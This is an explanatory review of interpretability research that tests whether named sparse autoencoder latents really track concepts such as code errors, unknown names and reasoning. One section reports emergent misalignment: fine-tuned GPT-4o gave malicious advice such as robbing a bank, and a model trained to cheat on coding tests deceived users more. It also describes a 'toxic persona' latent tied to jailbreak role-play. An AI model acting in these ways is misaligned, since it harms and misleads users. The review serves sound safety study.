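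Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, therefore built pairs of programs that differed only in the bug. They made small edits to correct programs, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and kept the edits that caused a test to fail. To get the same error in different styles, they also had a language model rewrite the faulty programs and kept the rewrites that failed in the same way as the originals.

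On one large set of Python tasks, a direction learned from these pairs separated other pairs of the same kind very well, but it did not work for choosing the correct program from several candidate solutions to a task. The direction may be specific to small planted edits, or the errors in complete solutions may be too varied for a single direction to detect.

This matters for the code-error latent, 1M/1013764, because the researchers' test prompts contain obvious planted errors. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues include a more typical mistake, in which a program should add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list but goes through the odd positions instead. The program runs without an error message and returns the wrong total. The published tests do not show whether the latent would respond to this kind of mistake.

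### Other languages and other interventions

The activity of 1M/1013764 in Python, C and Scheme suggests a representation of errors that does not depend on the programming language. In *CodeCircuit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on a larger scale in Gemma 2 2B. For each line of code, they mapped how active transcoder latents influenced one another and the output, then trained a classifier on the shape of the resulting network. When trained and tested on the same language, the classifier identified faulty lines with an AUROC of 0.80 for Python, 0.72 for C++ and 0.68 for Java. Its AUROC fell to between 0.53 and 0.62 when it was trained on one language and tested on another.

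He and colleagues emphasise that these transfer results still beat a baseline based on the model's confidence. But most of the advantage over guessing disappears, so much of what the classifier learned seems to be specific to a language. A few examples in C and Scheme are therefore weak evidence that the Sonnet latent works equally well across languages. The result does not contradict the Sonnet tests, which involved one latent in a different model and a very simple error.

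Even good performance within one language can have a superficial cause. Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, trained classifiers on groups of latents to tell faulty Java functions from their repaired versions. Their best F1 scores were 0.89 on a collection of only 90 bugs, and 0.76 and 0.67 on two other collections. They warn that the latents may reflect surface patterns in the tokens, citing the readable latents that Heap and colleagues found in random networks. Running the same classifiers on latents from a random network would test this.

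A part of the model that distinguishes good code from bad may also have little effect on what the model writes. Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, studied attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. For each of five types of security flaw, they ranked heads in Llama 3.1 8B by how well a classifier could tell safe from vulnerable code using each head's output. They then switched off the top 256 heads one at a time and measured the change in the model's preference for safe code. The correlation between the two rankings stayed between −0.072 and 0.072. Testing only good detectors may have weakened the correlation, but the most influential head tested for each flaw ranked between 65th and 250th as a detector.

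For this reason, the clamping results for 1M/1013764 add evidence that its activating examples could not provide. He et al. describe a related case in which Gemma 2 2B made a common mistake while writing its own binary search program. It wrote `high = mid` where the program needed `high = mid - 1`. The researchers traced the mistake to one transcoder latent, which they interpreted as a "greedy matching" habit. When they set it to zero, the model wrote the correct line and finished a working program. However, if the two versions of the line were already almost equally likely, many small disturbances could have had the same effect. Setting other, equally active latents to zero in the same program would show whether the effect was specific to this one.

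## Latents for unfamiliar names, hostile personas and reasoning

Some latents are named after a state of the model or a way of behaving, such as "doesn't recognise this name", "toxic persona" or "reflection". No list of characters or words defines these concepts, so researchers can't write a proxy for them like the one for Arabic script. Instead, they collect cases where they believe the state or behaviour is present and cases where they believe it is absent, then look for latents that are more active in the first set.

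This method needs controls that were largely unnecessary in the Arabic and DNA cases. Arabic letters are what "Arabic script" means, so a latent that responds to the letters responds to the concept. Words such as "wait" and "however" are only signs of reasoning, and a latent for those words could separate the two sets just as well as a latent for reasoning. Effects on the output are also harder to interpret. A random disturbance is very unlikely to make a model write Arabic, but it might make the model refuse a question, write more or score slightly better on a test.

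One useful control is text that has the outward signs of the state without the state itself, or the reverse. Another is a set of matched latents that resemble the studied latent in some respect, such as how often they are active, but have no supposed link to the concept. Researchers steer or ablate these latents in the same way as the studied one and compare the effects.

### Names a model knows and names it doesn't

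In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for latents that show whether a model recognises a name. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about each. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the rest. Because the labels depend on each model's own answers, the same name can be labelled differently for different models.

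They then recorded which latents were active on the last token of each name, and scored each latent by a simple difference:

$$\text{score}=\text{share of unknown names that activate it}-\text{share of known names that activate it}$$

For known-name latents, they reversed the subtraction. They ranked latents by their lowest score across the four types of name, so a latent that scored high only for athletes would rank low. They also excluded latents that were active on more than 2% of random tokens from ordinary text.

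In Gemma 2 2B, the best unknown-name latent is active on "Wilson Brown" (an invented player), "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The best known-name latent is active on "LeBron James", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". The invented titles consist of ordinary words, so odd spelling cannot explain the difference. Ferrando and colleagues also tested the latents on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-name latents were active on these titles more often, and the known-name latents less often.

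These tests don't rule out that the latents track how familiar a phrase is, rather than whether the model knows facts about the name. The names a model knows facts about are usually also names it has seen often. Comparing known and unknown names that are equally common on the web would help separate the two explanations.

The tests also provide little evidence of specificity in ordinary text. Unfamiliar names are rare there, so a latent active on 2% of tokens could pass the filter even if most of its activations were on something else.

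The evidence for an effect on behaviour is stronger. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names. Turning up the unknown-name latent made the model refuse almost every time, for all four types. Turning up the known-name latent reduced refusals only slightly, though in one example it led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown instead of refusing. To check whether any large push would cause refusals, they also steered with ten random latents at the same layer and strength.

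The steering vectors were about twice as long as the layer's usual activations, which raises the same doubt as the Golden Gate Bridge clamp. To avoid that problem, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they altered the weights so that no part of the model could write along the unknown-name latent's direction. Refusals fell sharply. This experiment needs its own control, such as removing the directions of other latents that are active about as often.

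The effect plausibly works through attention heads that fetch facts from a name. These heads attend less to unknown names than to known ones, and turning up the unknown-name latent made them attend less to known names too.

In a separate search for latents that predict wrong answers, the best one in an earlier Gemma chat model distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.732. Its strongest examples in ordinary text are about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. The label "something is unknown" fits those examples better than "the model is unsure", although the model may use one direction for both.

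Of the five claims about a latent, Ferrando and colleagues tested specificity and sensitivity on names they chose, and tested effect in some depth. Using the same search, they found similar latents with weaker effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, but this is a less demanding test than matching two latents' activations token by token. They did not compare the latents with single neurons.

### The toxic persona latent

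Researchers found that training OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) later found the same effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* after training on bad advice in fields such as health, law and car maintenance. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

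To find out what had changed inside the model, they used a dictionary of 2.1 million latents for GPT-4o's middle layer and narrowed it down in four steps:

1. They ran the original and retrained models on 44 prompts that tend to draw out malicious answers, and recorded each latent's average activation.
2. They ranked the latents by how much their activation had risen, averaged over nine misaligned models, and kept the top 1,000.
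3. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 and kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers while at most 10% of answers were incoherent.
4. They read the texts that activate those ten most strongly.

The latent with the strongest effect is labeled #10 because it ranked tenth. In ordinary text, it activates most on examples that are mostly toxic speech by morally questionable characters. In chat data, it activates strongly on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) that ask the model to play a character. Steering with it produces answers in the style of a comically evil character. Wang and colleagues therefore named it "toxic persona". Several of the other nine latents involve sarcasm.

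Turning the latent up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the retrained models. The first result is partly due to the search, which kept the ten of 1,000 candidates that best produced this effect. The second is more informative because the final selection used only upward steering in the original model. The limit on incoherence also makes it unlikely that steering merely damaged the model.

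The latent's activity perfectly separated aligned from misaligned models among those tested. Again, this partly follows from the method, because the researchers had ranked latents by how much their activity rose in nine of the misaligned models. The models trained on subtly wrong advice or insecure code are a fairer test because they were not used in the ranking. Controls trained on correct advice in the same fields rule out retraining itself, or the topic of the advice, as the cause of the rise.

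Openly malicious text in a model's own answers can't explain why the latent becomes more active when only a small share of the training data is bad. In mixed datasets with just 5% bad examples, the latent was already clearly more active, but the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose above zero only in mixtures with at least 25% bad health advice or 75% insecure code.

As with the DNA latent, whether that early activity is a success or a false alarm depends on the latent's name. Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o to cheat on coding tests. The resulting model scored zero for misalignment, but it deceived users more, and latent #10 was more active in it than in a model that had learned not to cheat. This looks like a false alarm if the latent is named "malicious character", but it is a success if the name is "undesirable behaviour of some kind".

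Calling a latent a "persona" also claims more than saying it represents a villain's tone of voice. Wang and colleagues note that retrained versions of another model, o3-mini, sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning. This fits the persona account, but the latents come from GPT-4o's dictionary. Steering with #10 increased illegal recommendations without increasing factual errors, so the latent does not make answers worse in every way. Neither result separates a character from its style. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) includes a test to separate them, because earlier work on activations had found persona and style entangled. It also requires matched random controls.

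Of the five claims, the one about the latent's effect has by far the most support. The evidence for specificity in ordinary text comes from the examples that activate the latent most strongly, which can mislead, as the Golden Gate Bridge latent showed. Wang and colleagues did not measure how often the latent misses toxic characters or look for a matching neuron. Their misaligned models are retrained copies of GPT-4o, so finding the latent in them is weak evidence that it would appear in independently trained models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that similar latents do appear in other models, in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They repeated the comparison on four models with public weights and again found latents related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm and deception. Steering with single latents made aligned models give misaligned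 answers up to 62% of the time, and brought the rate in misaligned models back to nearly normal.

### Reasoning latents chosen by ten words

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, studied a version of Llama 8B trained to write out long chains of reasoning in the manner of DeepSeek-R1. They compared DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on a set of problems with the reference solutions, and chose ten words that were much more common in the reasoning and that suggest hesitation or reconsideration. They then scored each of their dictionary's 65,536 latents by its activity near those words:

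$$\text{ReasonScore}_i=r_iH_i^{0.7}-o_i$$

Here $r_i$ is latent *i*'s share of all latents' average activation from two tokens before a reasoning word to three tokens after it, and $o_i$ is its share everywhere else. The factor $H_i$ favours latents that are active near several reasoning words, ranging from 0 for a latent active near only one to 1 for a latent equally active near all ten.

The researchers read examples for the 200 highest-scoring latents and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection. But the score increases with activity near particular words, so a latent that detects nothing but several of those words could score very high. Reading examples from reasoning text would not reveal this, because the words and the reasoning occur together there.

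The case for something deeper therefore depends on the steering results. Galichin and colleagues first steered with each of the 46 on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Nine improved accuracy by at least half a percentage point. With an accuracy near 90%, a single run on 500 problems has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so gains of that size could easily be chance. They then tested those nine, plus one that shortened the answers, on three benchmarks and reported seven of the ten:

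| Latent | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Change in length of reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| None | 53.3% | 93.2% | 50.0% | |
| 3942 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 46.5% | 10% to 15% shorter |
| 4395 | 56.7% | 95.4% | 52.0% | 5% to 19% longer |
| 16441 | 60.0% | 95.0% | 54.0% | 5% to 13% longer |
| 16778 | 56.7% | 94.0% | 51.0% | 14% to 21% longer |
| 25953 | 60.0% | 94.2% | 53.0% | 3% to 8% longer |
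| 46691 | 56.7% | 94.2% | 54.0% | 1% to 13% longer |
| 61104 | 66.7% | 95.0% | 53.0% | 3% to 8% shorter |

The largest gain, from 53.3% to 66.7%, is four more problems out of 30. It came from latent 61104, which made the model reason slightly less on all three benchmarks, so longer reasoning can't explain it. The table compares steering only with no steering. Because the selection used MATH-500, the best of 46 control latents put through the same selection might also have shown gains on that benchmark. This problem affects the gains on the other two benchmarks less, but there is no way to tell how unusual those gains are without controls.

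Galichin and colleagues also tested whether the 46 latents exist before a model learns to reason at length. They trained a dictionary for the base model on ordinary text, then continued training it on the reasoning model, on reasoning text or on both. None of the 46 latents had a close match in the original dictionary. Adding reasoning text alone produced matches for 4% of them, and switching to the reasoning model alone produced none. Making both changes produced matches for 60% or 51%, depending on the order of the changes.

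This counts against the idea that the cue words alone would create such latents in any model. However, the 46 latents came from a dictionary trained on the reasoning model, and half of its training data was reasoning text. Other latents from that dictionary might also be most likely to reappear under similar conditions. Repeating the comparison with latents unrelated to reasoning would show how much of the pattern is specific to the 46.

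The study tested specificity by reading examples and effect by steering. It did not test sensitivity or single neurons, and its evidence on recurrence comes from related dictionaries rather than an independently trained reasoning model.

### Cue words without reasoning, and reasoning without cue words

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested the cue-word explanation. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer, text collection and ranking method, they selected up to 100 latents that were more active on written reasoning than on ordinary web text. They included the sparse autoencoder that Galichin and colleagues had trained.

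For each latent, they found the tokens that activated it most strongly and inserted a few into ordinary text, typically three per 64-token passage. They measured the rise in activation with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group. A rise of at least 0.2, conventionally a small effect, counted as some dependence on tokens, and at least 0.8 counted as strong dependence.

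In the main experiments, between 45% and 90% of the latents met the lower standard. In the dictionary from Galichin and colleagues, 77% met it on one reasoning dataset and 59% on another. The share with strong dependence varied much more, from 1% in one test of Gemma 2 2B to 66% in one test of Gemma 3 4B, so the result depends heavily on the model and threshold.

Some latents did not respond to the inserted tokens. For up to 20 of these per setting, Ma and colleagues had the language model Gemini 3 Pro guess what each latent detects and write two kinds of counterexample. One was text without reasoning that should activate the latent to at least half its maximum on the reasoning samples. The other was a paraphrase of real reasoning that should keep the latent below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three of each. In the main experiments, none of the 248 latents tested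 this way qualified as a genuine reasoning latent.

One latent was active on arithmetic worked out in the first person, and also on bookshelf assembly instructions that began with the need to determine which board goes at the bottom. It was inactive on a paraphrase of a problem about sharing 17 candies between two children. Gemini concluded that the latent detects first-person planning language.

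The result is strong evidence against calling a latent "reasoning" just because it separates two collections of text. It is weaker evidence that the latents have nothing to do with reasoning. Working out which board goes at the bottom of a piece of furniture is arguably reasoning, even though it doesn't involve numbers. Some paraphrases also keep the conclusion but drop the process that led to it. One original passage considered where ethical problems in AI might arise, but its paraphrase only stated that they are most prominent in data collection, so a latent for deliberation should be inactive on the paraphrase.

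The search also lacks a positive control. A persistent adversary could probably find three false alarms and three misses for many good latents, including the Arabic-script latent, which is inactive on the prefix "al-". Running the same procedure on latents with well-established names would show how often it rejects good latents. The token test needs a control too, since inserting any three unexpected words might raise some latents' activity.

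Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect cue-word latents. They write the activations during reasoning as *a***v** + *b***g**, where **v** is a fixed direction for a cue such as "wait" and **g** is variation spread over *n* other directions. With a sparsity penalty of λ, the cue's latent keeps an activation of *a* − λ/2. The share of the spread-out part's squared length that survives is at most

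$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u},\qquad u=\frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b}$$

If *a* and *b* are both 1, λ is 0.4 and *n* is 100, the cue keeps an activation of 0.8, or 64% of its squared length, while at most about 5% of the rest remains. The penalty applies to each small component separately, so it removes variation that is large in total but spread thinly across many components. Ma and colleagues offer this argument only as motivation for their tests, because it leaves out much of how real autoencoders learn.

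Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma 3 12B with three of the latents. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% or 33.3%, depending on the latent, and accuracy on AIME 2024 fell for two latents and stayed the same for the third. Galichin and colleagues reported gains, but the models and latents differ. Ma and colleagues chose latents by Cohen's *d* instead of ReasonScore, so even in the shared dictionary they did not test the 46 latents as a group. They acknowledge that a latent might respond to both cue words and reasoning, or that reasoning might be spread across many latents.

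*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), which appeared four months after the critique, still describes ReasonScore as providing "direct evidence" that latents can expose reasoning mechanisms. A reply to Ma and colleagues would have to test the 46 latents themselves with cue words and paraphrases.

### Stricter rules from a neutrino detector

A study in particle physics shows what fuller controls look like. Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, examined a model that estimates a neutrino's direction from flashes of light in the Antarctic ice. They trained a dictionary of 1,024 latents and required each named latent to pass three checks, with thresholds fixed in advance and separate data for discovery, validation and intervention:

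- **Association:** The latent must distinguish events with the property from events without it, including in data that played no part in choosing it.
- **Selectivity:** It must still do so when the two groups match on five other variables, including total light and the number of pulses. The researchers also compare it with latents that are active about as often.
- **Causal relevance:** Changing it must affect the output more than changing matched control latents does.

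One latent responds to bright events with little sign of noise. It separated these from dim, noisy events with an AUROC of 0.91, which fell to 0.79 after matching, so other variables explained only part of the separation. These results supported the latent's label, but removing the latent changed the error in the estimated direction by only 0.034 degrees, compared with 0.024 degrees for the control latents. The model therefore made almost no use of it when estimating direction. When the researchers trained a new output stage to predict the size of the model's error, that stage did depend on the latent, which shows that a latent's causal relevance can differ between tasks.

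A second latent showed the opposite pattern. Its average activation rose with total light, which suggested the name "brightness", but it failed the selectivity check. Setting it to zero still increased the direction error by 15.0 degrees on bright events and 10.9 degrees on dim ones, and raising it above its natural value also made the estimates worse. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues concluded that it supports the representation as a whole instead of encoding how bright an event is. In a language model, steering such a latent could change refusals or test scores, and a researcher who had already named it "uncertainty" or "reflection" might take the change as confirmation of that name.

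## What hand-picked cases say about the typical latent

Researchers chose most of the latents in the earlier sections because they were easy to study. Bricken and colleagues describe their cases as "cherry-picked to be easier to analyze". Templeton and colleagues say the first four latents they present, including the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, are not meant to represent the rest.

Hand-picked cases prove that readable latents exist, but they are almost no evidence of how common such latents are, because researchers have so many to choose from. If only 1% of the 4,096 latents in A/1 were readable, Bricken and colleagues would still have had about 40 from which to pick the four they needed. The 34M dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has about 12 million live latents, so 1% would be 120,000.

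A few good cases are enough to refute the claim that no latent is cleaner than a neuron, and enough for someone who only wants to use the Arabic-script latent. But estimating the share of latents that are readable requires a fairly large random sample. For example, Neel Nanda's count of six readable latents out of eight is compatible with any true share from about 35% to 97%.

### A blinded rating of random latents

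Bricken and colleagues had one of their own number, Adam Jermyn, rate a random set of latents and neurons without being told which were which. They divided each unit's activations into 11 equal intervals between zero and its maximum, and sampled from these intervals. Jermyn formed a description of the unit from all its examples and the tokens it promotes, then scored each sampled interval separately:

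| What the rater judged | Points |
|---|---:|
| Confidence in the description | 0–3 |
| How well the strongly activating tokens fit it | 0–5 |
| How well the promoted tokens fit it | 0–3 |
| Whether promoted tokens that don't fit have clearly smaller effects | 0–1 |
| How specific the description is | 0–3 |

The maximum is 14, not 15, because the single point is available only when some promoted tokens don't fit, which rules out full marks for promoted tokens.

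Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant he could not form a hypothesis about the neuron. Bricken and colleagues considered anything scoring above 8 quite interpretable, though they called this threshold very subjective.

Slightly generous rating could not account for the gap between 12 and 0. The 12 itself is less certain, because Jermyn had helped write the rubric and there was no second rater to show how closely two people would agree. The blinding may also have been imperfect, since a set of unrelated texts hints that the unit is a neuron.

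Intervals with weaker activations fitted the descriptions less well. Because the intervals were evenly spaced, weak activations probably counted for much less than their share of the active tokens. Aizi found the same problem in the examples for the bridge latent. A latent could score 12 in its median interval and still fit its description poorly on most of the tokens that activate it.

The study also left out 168 dead latents and 292 that were active on fewer than one token in a million. Bricken and colleagues report that almost none of these rarely active latents are interpretable, and they suspect training the autoencoder produces them by accident. The 292 are about 7% of the live latents, so counting them all as zeros would barely change the median.

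To cover more latents, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude write a description of each one from its activating text. Claude then used the description to predict the latent's activations on 540 unseen tokens, and its predictions were more accurate for latents than for neurons. In a second test, Claude used the same descriptions to judge whether a token was strongly promoted by the latent or chosen at random, with half the tokens of each kind. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. Assuming Claude guessed whenever it didn't know the answer, it knew about 48% of the answers for latents and 16% for neurons.

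The second test is more informative because it checks whether descriptions based on what activates a latent also predict what the latent does. But an average of 74% is compatible with many latents having descriptions that don't help predict their effects.

### Random latents and neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues made similar comparisons in a much larger model. They read examples for 50 random latents and 50 random neurons, and found that the neurons typically responded to several unrelated contexts. Claude 3 Opus then described 100 random latents and 100 random neurons and predicted their activations on new text, and its predictions were more accurate on average for the latents. Random latents also scored higher than neurons from the preceding layer on the four-level scale used for the bridge latent.

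Neurons are a weak baseline, however, because the median neuron in the 2023 study scored zero. A latent can be much easier to describe than a neuron and still have a description that is often wrong.

Templeton and colleagues also checked whether latents merely copy neurons. They compared the activations of a random subset of latents from the 1M dictionary with those of every neuron in all earlier layers. For 82% of these latents, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less, and the researchers concluded that the vast majority of latents have no strongly correlated neuron.

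A correlation of 0.3 is far above chance, though. In a hypothetical sample of 100,000 tokens and 250,000 neurons, if the neurons were unrelated to the latent and their activations behaved like ordinary random noise, the highest correlation would be only about 0.015. The 18% of latents above 0.3 therefore have a real link to some neuron, and many of the others probably do too.

Superposition would produce links of about this size. Suppose a neuron responds equally strongly to ten equally common topics, all of them rare, and a latent responds to just one of the ten. Their correlation would be about √(1/10), or 0.32. Nine tenths of the neuron's activations would concern other topics, so someone reading its examples probably wouldn't name it after the latent's topic. This fits Templeton and colleagues' finding that, for a random set of latents, the best-matching neurons had almost nothing in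 common with the latents in meaning. Some latents among the 18% could still be close copies of neurons.

Even a high average score on a random sample doesn't establish that the dictionary has found the model's own concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports scores for 200 random live latents from each of several dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. Latents averaged 0.90 in an ordinary dictionary and 0.88 in one where the researchers kept every decoder direction close to its random starting value. Those directions could still learn a good deal, because the constraint was a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, which allows a component of up to 0.6 at right angles to the starting value. When the researchers fixed the encoder weights at random values, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. The score therefore drops when a dictionary is badly damaged, but it barely differs between learned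 directions and largely random ones.

### How often latents respond when they should

All these ratings begin with text that activates the latent, so they don't test sensitivity. Most of the showcased latents weren't tested for sensitivity either. Tian and colleagues made it possible to test thousands of latents at once.

For each latent, they collected 15 short excerpts that activate it, made up of the ten strongest and five others drawn with a preference for stronger activations. They marked the activating tokens and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten new texts that share whatever the excerpts have in common. A latent's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it. They gave the model no description of the latent, so a bad description could not lower the score. In early trials that included descriptions, the new texts activated the latents less often, apparently because many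 descriptions were too general.

Most latents had high sensitivity, but the average fell from 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries with 65,000 latents to 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million, so the rate of misses roughly doubled. The decline remained after Tian and colleagues adjusted for how often the latents are active, and it also appeared in nested dictionaries, which are designed to prevent problems of this kind.

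Human judges rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the real examples themselves. Some texts may have failed simply because too little text came before the word that should have activated the latent. About 30% of the new texts had five or fewer tokens before that word, and failures were more common when this lead-in was short. Eight latents with interpretability scores above 0.9 did not activate on any of their new texts, and short lead-ins may explain three of these cases.

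The averages cover a favourable selection of latents. To be included, a latent had to have 15 examples in two million tokens, which excludes latents active less than about once in 130,000 tokens. It also had to stay active when the researchers shortened its examples to about 20 tokens. These rules removed 51% of the latents in the 65,000-latent dictionaries and 79% in the million-latent ones.

Turner, Jermyn and Batson (2024), in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, tested the showcased Sonnet latents. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 snippets of ordinary text and rate from 0 to 10 how relevant each snippet was to a latent's name. They used a lenient standard, counting a latent as active on a snippet if it was active on any of the 128 tokens. Even so, the latents for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions were inactive on most of the snippets where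 their concept was present. The brain-science latent was inactive on a passage about why nerve fibres fail to grow through scars, and the tourist-attraction latent was inactive on one about Angkor Wat. The Golden Gate Bridge comes up too rarely in the snippets to test its latent.

The three latents ranked between the top 0.1% and the top 10% of their dictionaries for sensitivity to their own concepts, so other latents were more sensitive. One of these more sensitive latents, 1M/11480, responds to descriptions of the history of tourist attractions and was active in every snippet rated 9 or 10. The most sensitive latent for brain sciences was less specific and seems to respond to accounts of experiments on people, whatever the topic.

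These poor results are compatible with the high averages in Tian and colleagues' study. Tian and colleagues used texts that imitate a latent's own examples, while Turner and colleagues sampled from everything the latent's name covers. A latent with too broad a name can do well on the first test and fail the second. Anthropic's August 2024 update describes a "flower" latent that is active on a description of one kind of flower but not another. Anyone relying on a latent's name needs the second kind of test.

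Interpretability scores only weakly predict such gaps. Bolik and colleagues compared prompts containing a noun with and without an added adjective, and found that the adjective switched some latents off. These latents tended only weakly to have lower interpretability scores than those that stayed on.

### What the published cases leave out

The Arabic-script latent is a fair guide to latents for other rare and sharply bounded kinds of text, at least in dictionaries like A/1. For the rest of that dictionary, the ratings support a weaker expectation, that most live latents have a description that fits their stronger activations. The bridge latent is an even weaker basis for generalising. It is a latent for one famous proper name in a dictionary of 34 million latents, and the three other Sonnet latents that Turner and colleagues tested differ from it in sensitivity.

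A dictionary with a latent for one landmark may not have one for another. Sonnet can list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in the 34M dictionary. In tests on chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, a dictionary was more likely than not to have a latent for a concept once the concept's frequency in the training data reached roughly one divided by the number of live latents. For the 34M dictionary, that is about one in 12 million. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found a similar bias toward common features in artificial data with 3,200 known features, some common and many rare. Three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%, nearly all of them among the most common.

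Latents that are active very often are also missing from the showcases. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examines latents that are active on more than 10%, or even 50%, of tokens, which earlier researchers had suspected were artefacts. It classifies some as tracking a token's position in the text and others as tracking entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token. The examples for such a latent look like ordinary text, so a reader could easily dismiss it as noise. Specificity is also a poor test for these latents, because a score of 81%, like the Arabic-script latent's, would be only 1.6 times the base rate for a property that half of all tokens have.

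Other latents lack a convenient name. One of the larger 2023 dictionaries has over a hundred latents that respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different context, such as physics or mathematics. Bricken and colleagues were struck by how many such latents they found. A proxy for "the" in physics would have to recognise physics as well as the word. In the snippet test, the latent most responsive to text about transit infrastructure was so hard to interpret that Turner and colleagues labelled it "unknown".

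Published cases also overrepresent strongly active latents, although a weakly active one can matter to the answer, as the California latent did in the Kobe Bryant example.

Some faults can't be found by examining latents one at a time, even if the latents are chosen at random. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes "incoherent splitting", in which two latents share a concept with no meaningful boundary between them. For example, one might be active on "integral" and "algebra" and the other on "derivative" and "theorem". A rater who saw only one of them would take it for a clean mathematics latent, and would have to compare the two to see the problem.

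## Hours of work per latent and the size of a dictionary

Neither Bricken and colleagues nor Templeton and colleagues report how many hours they spent on any latent, but both groups list who did the work. Bricken and colleagues name seven people who took part in a detailed analysis of many latents. Most of the seven also built tools for it, including the plots that compare a latent with its proxy, the ablation software, the clamped sampling and the interface for browsing latents. They say they rated only 162 latents and neurons in their blinded rating because the process was "labor intensive".

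For the 2024 paper, one researcher analyzed the specificity of the bridge latent and three other latents, with help or guidance from four colleagues. Another researcher led the work on the code-error latent. Anthropic's interpretability team had 18 people at the time.

### Three grades of work

The amount of work done on each latent varies greatly between studies. In the quickest, someone glances at the examples that activate a latent most strongly and decides whether they have anything in common. A rated reading takes longer, because the rater also looks at weaker activations, writes a description and scores how well it fits. A full investigation tests all five claims, as Bricken and colleagues did for the Arabic-script latent.

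Kim and colleagues provide the most detailed timings. They had three interpretability researchers sort latents from a 16,384-latent dictionary for Google's Gemma 2 9B. For each latent, the researchers could see examples from four levels of activation, along with machine-written descriptions and their scores, and chose a category such as "well-explained" or "noisy activation". The three made 473 judgments in 371 minutes, or about 47 seconds each. Some latents needed several judgments, so the time per final verdict averaged about 80 seconds. This work falls between a glance and a rated reading, since the researchers saw weak activations but did not have to write descriptions or test effects.

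Verdicts reached this quickly are not very reliable. For the 33 latents that two or more researchers happened to judge, their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was between 0.48 and 0.66. One researcher rejected the description "missing" for latent 10361 after finding few matches in its examples, but reversed the verdict after looking more closely and finding phrases such as "citation omitted". One of the paper's authors later labelled 233 of the latents more carefully, consulting a language model's reasoning, which took about eight hours, or two minutes per latent.

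Published studies in which people rated latents report the number of raters and latents, but not the hours spent. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), five raters judged 150 latents from one model and seven raters judged 192 from another. They marked each latent as interpretable, uninterpretable or maybe interpretable, and wrote an explanation where they could. They paid most attention to the examples that activated the latent most strongly. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) used examples from the full range of activations, and its five raters each judged one latent from each of 81 dictionaries.

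These samples were meant for comparing autoencoder designs, and they cover very little of any one dictionary. The dictionaries in *Jumping Ahead* had about 131,000 latents each, so five ratings per dictionary left more than 99.99% of the latents unread. In their work on attention layers, Kissane and colleagues read 30 random live latents from each of 14 layers in three models, as well as the ten latents most closely tied to each of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small.

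An earlier post on the attention-layer work, *Sparse Autoencoders Work on Attention Layer Outputs*, gives a rough upper limit on the time deeper investigations take, because the whole project was a two-week sprint. In that time, the researchers trained a dictionary of 16,384 latents, looked briefly at 50 of them and investigated three closely. One of the three responds to a repeated word if "board" followed it the first time. For example, it is active on the second "black" in a text that has already mentioned a blackboard.

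The researchers wrote a proxy for this pattern and compared it with the latent over a million tokens. They read all 68 cases where the proxy matched but the latent was inactive, and judged that "board" was not a sensible prediction in any of them. Ablating the latent made the model's predictions worse, and 82% of the increase in loss fell on tokens where "board" was the correct next token. They also identified the attention head that supplies most of the latent's input.

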